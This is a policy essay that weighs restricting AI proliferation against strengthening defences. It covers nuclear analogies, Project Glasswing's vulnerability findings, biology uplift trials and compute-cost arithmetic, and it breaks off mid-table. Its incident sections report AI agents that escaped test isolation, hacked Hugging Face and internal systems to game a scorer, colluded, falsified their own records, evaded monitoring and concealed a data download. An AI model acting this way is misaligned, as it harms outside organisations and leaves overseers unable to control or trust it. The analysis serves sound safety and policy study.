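The Cold War gives some reason to think that restricting the spread of a technology can work. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, with many others following as costs fell. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly worked together to prevent this, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

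But that success came from keeping weapons away from other governments, which is much closer to what Hendrycks says would be too hard with AI. It shows that bitter rivals can cooperate when both fear the same thing, but it is weaker evidence that they could keep software from a terrorist.

### What uranium has that software lacks

Lauren Kahn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the whole comparison with nuclear non-proliferation is a mistake. They were answering people such as Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who want an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. They don't mention *Superintelligence Strategy*, but their objections apply to any plan that treats chips like uranium.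 Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, and his Center for AI Safety funds it, according to his author page there, *Dan Hendrycks*.

Their most important objection is that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as effectively as uranium. A nuclear chain reaction needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are scarce, so the countries that control the supply can act as a cartel and decide who gets any. But a cartel only works if outsiders have no other source. People can copy a model or a training method as often as they like, and companies have commercial reasons to make their models widely available.

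Chips are the closest equivalent, but Kahn and Horowitz don't think they are close enough. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American controls. Chinese companies may eventually learn to make comparable chips, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Controlling the best chips also won't stop criminals if open-weight models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for them.

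AI also differs from nuclear technology in having thousands of uses rather than one overwhelmingly important strategic use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) carried a related objection, that AI has no distinction as sharp as the one between civil and military nuclear programmes. Power stations generally use uranium that is far less enriched than bomb material, so an inspector can learn a lot by measuring its enrichment, but no similar measurement of a chip would show whether its owner was designing a vaccine or a virus.

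Kahn and Horowitz also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. Unlike an old model, even an old bomb transforms a country's position. They would rather have AI governed by bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

These objections are most convincing against a plan to keep AI from other governments. Smuggling into China shows that a large, rich country can evade export controls, but not that a terrorist cell could collect enough chips to train a frontier model. The argument about degrees is also weaker when applied to terrorism. A country may benefit from each small improvement in AI, but the danger from a small group could rise sharply once a model can get an amateur past the last difficult step in making a pathogen.

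Kahn and Horowitz compare AI that might help a country build weapons to physics PhDs, which can also make this easier but which nobody regulates like weapons. But each physicist takes years to train, while anyone can copy a model's weights quickly. Governments also control some knowledge about weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people with access to sensitive weapons research are vetted and continuously monitored.

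The nuclear analogy holds up best for large collections of chips. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, chips resemble nuclear material because they are finite physical inputs that the final product requires, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Governments can count and seize chips, which they can't do with published weights. They can guard a secret file as they guard a weapon design, but one leak can undo years of good security. The analogy therefore supports compute security far better than information security or safeguards, even though those two matter more against a terrorist who only needs to run an existing model.

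### What the authors have said since

The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, CAIS AF, later recommended the same strategy for the American government's AI Action Plan. It called for securing the AI chip supply chain as part of nonproliferation.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja defended the threat of sabotage against its critics but did not revise the three levers. They called the parallel between their kind of deterrence and nuclear deterrence "pedagogical" and said their argument rests on the particular features of AI.

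That answer protects deterrence from some of the criticism of nuclear analogies, but it would be harder to give for compute security. *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", so it matters a great deal whether chips stay as scarce and as necessary as uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to use chip tracking, along with data centre inspections, to let rival states see what each other is building, which would make the same tools part of a limit on development.

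## The case for accepting spread and strengthening defences

Hendrycks and colleagues want to control access so that governments have time to build defences. Other writers would put most of the effort into the defences, because they expect dangerous AI capabilities to reach large numbers of people eventually. They want power companies, hospitals and software makers to be ready.

Toner accepts most of the case for nonproliferation. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that somebody would try, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions of people. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must therefore keep such models from most people indefinitely. She is also impatient with open-source advocates who show that a ban would fail without addressing the danger that would remain.

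### Why a lasting ban gets harder to enforce

Toner's main reason is that terrorists need only a fixed level of capability, which more people can afford each year. To enforce a ban, a government would at first have to watch only a few companies with enormous data centres. Eventually it would have to watch everyone who owns a high-end gaming chip, and it would miss many of them, so the ban would become more invasive and less effective.

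Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make the same point in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) about any rule tied to an absolute level of capability. They argue that such a rule would apply to a growing number of small developers, and someday perhaps to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

Restrictions can become more intrusive even if legislators don't seek more power. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a fairly narrow ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. Today it would apply to a few companies. If the cost of training such a model kept falling, the same ban would eventually apply to university departments and hobbyists, and officials could only enforce it by finding out what those people were doing on their own computers.

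Toner notes that some people in AI safety have openly argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology. She asks those who don't want this to stop implying that they do. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want something much more modest, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. She suspects that some of them are really worried about AI takeover and talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable.

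Toner thinks Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception in wanting an indefinite ban. That seems a little unfair, since they also accept that nonproliferation can't last for ever. Both sides agree that defences have to improve before the controls fail, but they disagree about whether defences or controls deserve most of the money and political effort, and about how intrusive the controls should be in the meantime.

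### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner's adaptation buffer runs from when experts can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI until attackers can do it. She wants governments to treat the end of this period as a deadline. To prepare for cyberattacks, they could help infrastructure companies rework their security, get the best AI models built into widely used defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, expand disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment, and invest in broad-spectrum antivirals or a universal flu vaccine. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

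Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a while, so that open equivalents appear months or years later. Toner supports this and is happy to call it nonproliferation. Researchers can also start the buffer earlier by forecasting a dangerous capability sooner, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with them.

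An earlier forecast is useful only if somebody acts on it. But forecasting costs much less than a ban and nobody loses access to anything, so it is probably easier to defend politically.

Toner acknowledges that her strategy might fail. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would help if an AI system escaped control, because societies have often adapted to criminals using new tools but have no experience with machines more capable than people.

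### Blocking an attack at several points

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to identify the defences a particular threat calls for. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Restrictions on development and spread act on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those steps as given and acts on the other three through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy. They borrow the distinction from climate policy, where some money goes to cutting emissions and some to living with a warmer climate.

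One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the group has downloaded a capable model and wants to shut down a city's electricity.

**Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. Governments can agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists together, and can get better at spotting intruders who are already inside a utility's network. The threat of prosecution may not be much of a deterrent here because, according to the paper, small groups may fear retaliation less than governments do.

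**Defence** makes the attempt more likely to fail. The utility can use AI to find and patch flaws in its software before the group finds them. Utilities can also warn each other about attacks.

**Remedy** limits the damage if the power goes out anyway. Hospitals can keep backup power, engineers can rehearse restarting the grid, and the government can compensate people who lose money.

Most of these measures would work just as well against an attacker who used a stolen model, a home-made one, or no AI at all. This gives them an advantage over rules that depend on controlling every copy of a model. However, the paper makes no claim about how well any particular measure works. Some threats are also much harder to remedy than a power cut, because engineers can restart a grid within days or weeks but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen.

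They present adaptation as a complement to restriction. They even recommend staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a new model, because it gives everyone else time to adapt.

### The price of extraordinary measures

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who compare AI to electricity and the internet, are more suspicious of restrictions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules on what companies may release. They ask three things about a proposed measure:

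1. Does it restrict people because of harm that somebody predicts, rather than harm that has happened?
2. Does it burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as toolmakers whose product a criminal might misuse?
3. Does it bypass normal government, for example through an emergency declaration?

A measure needn't meet all three criteria to count as extraordinary, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. A measure is also more extraordinary if something less restrictive would achieve the same goal. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls modest on this scale, and voluntary testing before release milder still.

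The third criterion concerns how a government adopts a rule, not what the rule does. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill after ordinary debate, the law would meet only the first two criteria, despite its 20-year prison terms. The first criterion is hard to satisfy for the worst threats, because a government would not have proof of an AI-designed pandemic until one occurred. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that precaution is sometimes justified.

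Kapoor and Narayanan compare restricting AI with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. With AI, they think export controls and similar measures can delay wide access by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones, and limit access even to hosted models. It might end up deciding what researchers could publish, or whether they could move abroad. Governments would face the same demands with the next powerful digital technology. Kapoor and Narayanan don't quantify these burdens, so their account doesn't show whether they would be justified to prevent a very large attack.

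There are precedents for accepting spread and strengthening defences. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. It eventually gave way, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Automated tools have for years been better than people at finding flaws in software. Anyone can download them, including criminals, but defenders have gained more, partly because they have better access to the systems they are testing.

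These are good reasons to doubt that hacking tools always favour the attacker. They are much weaker evidence about biology, because a company can send out a software update far faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make all of these harder to get by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous substances.

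The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, also argues for open models in particular. Users can adapt them, run them on their own machines and often pay less, so open models give small businesses an alternative to a few large suppliers. They also make it harder for a government to control people's access to information by pressuring those suppliers. Cato argues that if American law held back open models, American industry would become less competitive abroad, where demand for such models would continue.

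Cato says it is misguided to think open models are inherently dangerous, but it doesn't address the fact that a developer can't withdraw a published model or stop users from removing its safeguards. Its argument is more useful for explaining the drawbacks of a ban than for showing that the danger is small.

### Whether defences can be ready in time

One objection is that strengthening a society's defences takes years, while the buffer may last only months. Utilities have to replace old equipment, and a new vaccine needs trials and factories. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

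Anthropic has made the same point about software. In April 2026, it wrote in *Project Glasswing* that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. By June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it expected that within six to twelve months many other companies would have models as good at hacking as its own best one.

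Toner replies that this is a reason to start early and to delay wide release a little. Some defences are also fairly quick to put in place. A government can buy masks long before it has a universal flu vaccine, and a company can require a second login step without replacing its equipment.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that relying on a ban would leave a country worse off when the ban failed. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat the ban, and a government that had neglected everything else would have nothing to fall back on. That seems right, and it is a reason for governments to build defences, but it doesn't show that the defences will be ready.

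Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that defences might not be strengthened, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the American federal government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can do much of it alone. They would rather fix the normal process of government. That is worth doing, but it is a poor way to prepare for a threat that may arrive next year.

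### Project Glasswing, the first large test

Since April 2026 defenders have had a head start. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company didn't release it to the public, but gave access to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large firms, along with more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, and promised them up to $100 million in free use. This was the kind of short, limited restriction on spread that Toner supports, and it was meant to let defenders use the model first.

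The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic's first update in late May reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

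By October the count was far higher. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. More than 33,000 of the flaws were of critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times greater, because it surveyed only some partners.

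Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), developers had released a little over 9,300 patches, or about one for every 14 flaws, though the survey covered just 33 organisations.

The gap is widest in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies checking their own code did much better, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

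Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed Anthropic's public records since the launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings in open-source software as of 2 November, of which Anthropic had listed 7,349 publicly and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

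The figure of 217 is probably too low. Garrity has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) also noted that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard while its detailed list showed 202. Even 442 would be a small share of the findings.

The findings also vary in quality. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic has said that it is "bottlenecked" on people to check what its models find. It now lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings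 themselves, which shifts that work from Anthropic to them.

After the May update, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already called the project a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Withholding such details is standard practice in the industry, but it means outsiders have to take most of the 129,000 on trust.

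Garrity also reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws he traced, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers found them. None of the published counts show whether successful attacks have become rarer.

His figures on duplicates are more worrying. Anthropic had marked two findings as duplicates in September and well over 1,600 by November. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw. So far those others seem to have been mostly researchers and maintainers, but attackers with a good model could find the same flaws.

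Early access also favours organisations that already have strong security teams. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, small businesses and local power companies. At first, partners also faced limits on sharing what they had learned. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed these limits in May, after Representative Josh Gottheimer and others complained that smaller organisations would lose out. In August the company announced $35 million in free use for open-source maintainers and the defence of critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). More free use of a model that finds flaws won't help much if there are too few people to check and fix those flaws, though it may help maintainers who use the model to write patches.

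Defenders also have to repeat the work as models improve. Mozilla has been hardening Firefox with successive Claude models all year, and its engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes him as saying that the version of Mythos Anthropic released in November roughly doubled the discovery rate of the one before. Mozilla can update Firefox after every round, but many power and water systems go years without an update, so a patch may not protect them before the next model arrives.

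## Whether the danger comes from outsiders with access or from the developers' own systems

If most of the danger comes from outsiders, governments can control access and leave research alone. Access controls do nothing about danger that starts inside the laboratories, because the developer already has the model. Stronger defences help whoever the attacker is.

The best experiment on outsiders, published in 2026, found little effect. In the same year, AI agents belonging to several leading developers broke into real organisations. This doesn't prove that the developers' own systems are the bigger danger. The experiment used models from mid-2025, and developers can search their own records for incidents, while criminals don't publish theirs.

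### What AI adds to a novice in a laboratory

Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, called a cheap open model "the perfect assistant" for a non-state actor seeking a weapon of mass destruction. They may be right, but they gave no measurements of uplift, which is how much AI adds to what a person could already do with other tools, such as a search engine.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and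 OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters that usually screen dangerous requests.

The tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the three core tasks, participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce particles of a virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

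Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, because they often gave the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like.

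Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect therefore looks unlikely for those models, but a moderate one doesn't. People with models also got further on average, even when they didn't finish.

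A real attacker would have a harder job in some ways, because the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made DNA fragments, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, might have a trained biologist in the group, and would now have newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

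Other studies suggest that AI helps more with computer-based biology than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early exercises, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, that found no significant benefit even for planning an attack. It also describes a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity tasks done entirely on computers. The comparison is rough because these studies used different tasks and probably different models.

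Automation could let some of that computer ability carry over to laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Every agent beat the median human expert at writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In a follow-up experiment, a robot running code from one OpenAI model assembled DNA. These results don't show that a novice could use such an agent to make a pathogen. But the screening result weakens the case for relying on DNA suppliers to stop an attacker who already has a capable model.

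The newest trial does little to settle the matter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small test of whether its model Beam would give a novice more help than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says that because the sample was small and contained a large outlier, it can conclude only that neither model offers "material bio uplift". That doesn't follow, because a small, noisy sample is a reason to doubt reassuring conclusions too. Comparing two models also can't show how much more either would help a novice than a search engine would.

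For biology, then, the case for restricting spread depends mostly on a forecast about newer models, so it favours measures that governments could drop if the forecast proved wrong.

### Attackers who use AI to break into computers

A model's ability on a computer is a better guide to the danger from hacking than to dangers that involve laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asks agents to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of information. OpenAI (2026) cites the institute's results as evidence that models such as its own GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, multi-step attacks.

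These tests measure what a model can do by itself with its cyber filters switched off. They don't measure uplift, because they don't compare what a criminal can do with the model to what the same criminal can do without it. Still, a person who only has to start an agent and leave it running needs less skill than one who has to follow a model's advice at a laboratory bench. Good results on simulated networks are therefore stronger evidence of a danger from outsiders than good results on a biology exam.

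Outsiders are already using AI in attacks. Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, found attackers using freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. The attacks took a few hours from first entry to final damage, down from days. Victims who did not fully remove the intruders suffered a second, deeper attack within days.

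This is direct but thin evidence of misuse. CERT-In's account suggests that AI makes attacks faster, but it doesn't establish whether the attackers could have succeeded without AI. Their motive suggests they were ordinary criminals rather than terrorists seeking mass casualties. Because they used tools that anyone can get, tighter security at the leading laboratories would probably not have stopped them. Restrictions on publishing future models might limit what such people can do next.

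### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

The clearest evidence of danger inside a laboratory comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing its agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these problems began looking for ways to cheat.

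They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for useful information about the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

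Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. These agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

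The agents seem to have had a narrow aim. OpenAI first reported that they were seeking the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many were also interested in falsifying the records of their own actions, and the investigators found some successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but an agent that can falsify its records for one purpose could do so for another.

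For their investigation, the three researchers spent only six days in total at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the researchers say that, apart from the removals they disclosed, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not grasp its significance. On 8 July, the company rebuilt the affected system, and agents got back onto the internet through it the same day. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led to the discovery only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

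### Failures at other laboratories

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the connection open. One model's malicious software ran on 15 real systems.

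The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it had reached real systems but continued. Another inferred that it might be on the internet, then rejected the idea. The newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real. This is encouraging, but Anthropic rightly warns that three incidents can't establish a trend.

Models also exceeded their instructions in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI (2026) says the institute identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access without specifying how they could use it. Meta has also disclosed hacking by its models, according to Axios. In India, developers told CERT-In that their agents had read confidential business records during tests.

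Some failures took months to become public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a nearly abandoned German website. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks. The company has since promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. Nobody can tell how many other cases there are until outsiders can check the records.

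### Accident or loss of control

One could dismiss many of these cases as badly run safety tests. Developers told models to hack, removed safeguards, and sometimes left them connected to the internet by mistake. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

By the end of August, Anthropic had become more critical of its models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor operational security but also identified two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

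Anthropic also tested where such behaviour might come from by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. None of the public models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as much. This suggests that a developer can create or reduce the danger during training, but it doesn't show that better training exercises would be enough for a much more capable model.

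The explanation that developers had told their models to hack also doesn't cover every case. OpenAI now lists 19 incidents of unauthorised behaviour, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one, a model asked to find public information entered an organisation's internal system, altered it, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It didn't tell the evaluators it had done this. Finding public information doesn't require breaking into anything, so this looks more like a failure of control than a hacking exercise that went beyond its limits.

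Even so, these incidents were far less severe than the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. OpenAI's agents often interfered with each other, and people eventually stopped them. Still, the incidents show that a developer can lose track of what its models are doing, and that good intentions and an isolated test environment may not be enough to keep outsiders safe.

### Which restrictions would have helped

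Nobody leaked or stole a model's weights in any of these cases. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying only a small number of its staff used the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access to it. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape.

Most restrictions on spread, such as bans on publishing weights or customer identity checks, would therefore have made no difference, because the developers were running the models themselves or had given them to approved testers. Requiring tests before release might even make such accidents more common, since testers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do.

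Security for weights is a partial exception. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts that can reach its weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing connections by default. It made these changes to guard against both thieves and its own models hacking their way out. But the changes would not have prevented its July incidents, because those happened in a partner's test environment.

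A halt would have prevented the Hugging Face attack if it had begun before OpenAI trained the main model responsible. But the incidents support much narrower rules on what developers do in-house. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that an environment is sealed, confirm that every problem has a solution, state clearly which systems are off limits, and monitor agents in real time. A law could require the same precautions for internal tests and training while letting research continue.

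The argument for going further is that precautions can fail. OpenAI believed its test environment was highly isolated, but its agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. If more capable models keep finding such flaws faster than developers fix them, a rule that only requires isolation won't be enough. That would favour delaying more capable models until developers can show they can contain them.

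The same breach also strengthens the case for restricting spread. It showed that current models can break into a real company, and an outsider with a similar model could do so on purpose. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

These incidents also support the case for strengthening defences instead. Claude got into the three organisations using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed, and neither had any of the Indian firms. Ordinary security improvements would have helped whether the intruder was a criminal or a laboratory's runaway agent. Hugging Face did notice, and it was already using its own open-source models to investigate when OpenAI made contact, which counts against rules that would keep capable open models from defenders.

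### Evidence that could shift the balance

A larger laboratory trial with current models would provide the most useful evidence on biological risk. If novices with AI completed the lab work far more often than novices without it, restricting the spread of such models would become urgent. If the difference stayed small, governments would have a stronger case for focusing on materials and equipment. Reflection has begun wet-lab trials for more capable models. But *BioTIER* (2026) describes such studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, so their results may keep arriving after developers have released the next models.

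The case for restricting developers depends largely on whether companies can fix the causes of these failures. METR wants independent researchers to investigate them. According to The Decoder, the researchers would need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. They could also remove parts of that data to see what changed. If the behaviour came from a few flawed exercises and disappeared when developers fixed them, rules for safer training and testing might be enough. If it persisted or grew worse as models became more capable, the case for restricting development would be much stronger.

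Governments may have to decide before they have either kind of evidence. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

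## How long a dangerous capability can be kept scarce

Restricting the spread of a model only delays others from gaining its capabilities, and a government needs some idea of how long the delay will last before it can judge whether the restriction is worthwhile. The length of the delay depends largely on how quickly training gets cheaper.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out the basic analysis, adapted from a 2020 paper by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe. Training gets cheaper partly because better chips do more computation per dollar, and partly because better methods need less computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

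These savings let someone with a small budget train a model that only a large company could have afforded a few years earlier, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let the large company train a better model for the same money, which the paper calls the performance effect. The biggest spenders will therefore usually develop a dangerous capability first, and smaller groups will reach it later.

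### How long a small group would have to wait

Pilz and colleagues don't calculate the delay, but the arithmetic is simple if the cost falls at a steady rate. Suppose that training a model with a certain ability costs C today, and that the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it will be C/g^t. A group with a budget of B can afford the model once the cost has fallen to B, which takes

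t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If a dangerous capability costs $100 million today and a group has $1 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold before the group can afford it. That takes about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, and about 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold a year.

A government could try to lengthen the wait by raising the group's costs, for instance with chip controls that force it to buy from smugglers. If the controls multiply the cost by ten, the group has to wait for the cost to fall by another factor of ten, which takes ln(10)/ln(g) years.

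| Annual fall in cost (g) | Wait for a group with $1 million | Extra wait if a control multiplies its costs by ten |
|---|---|---|
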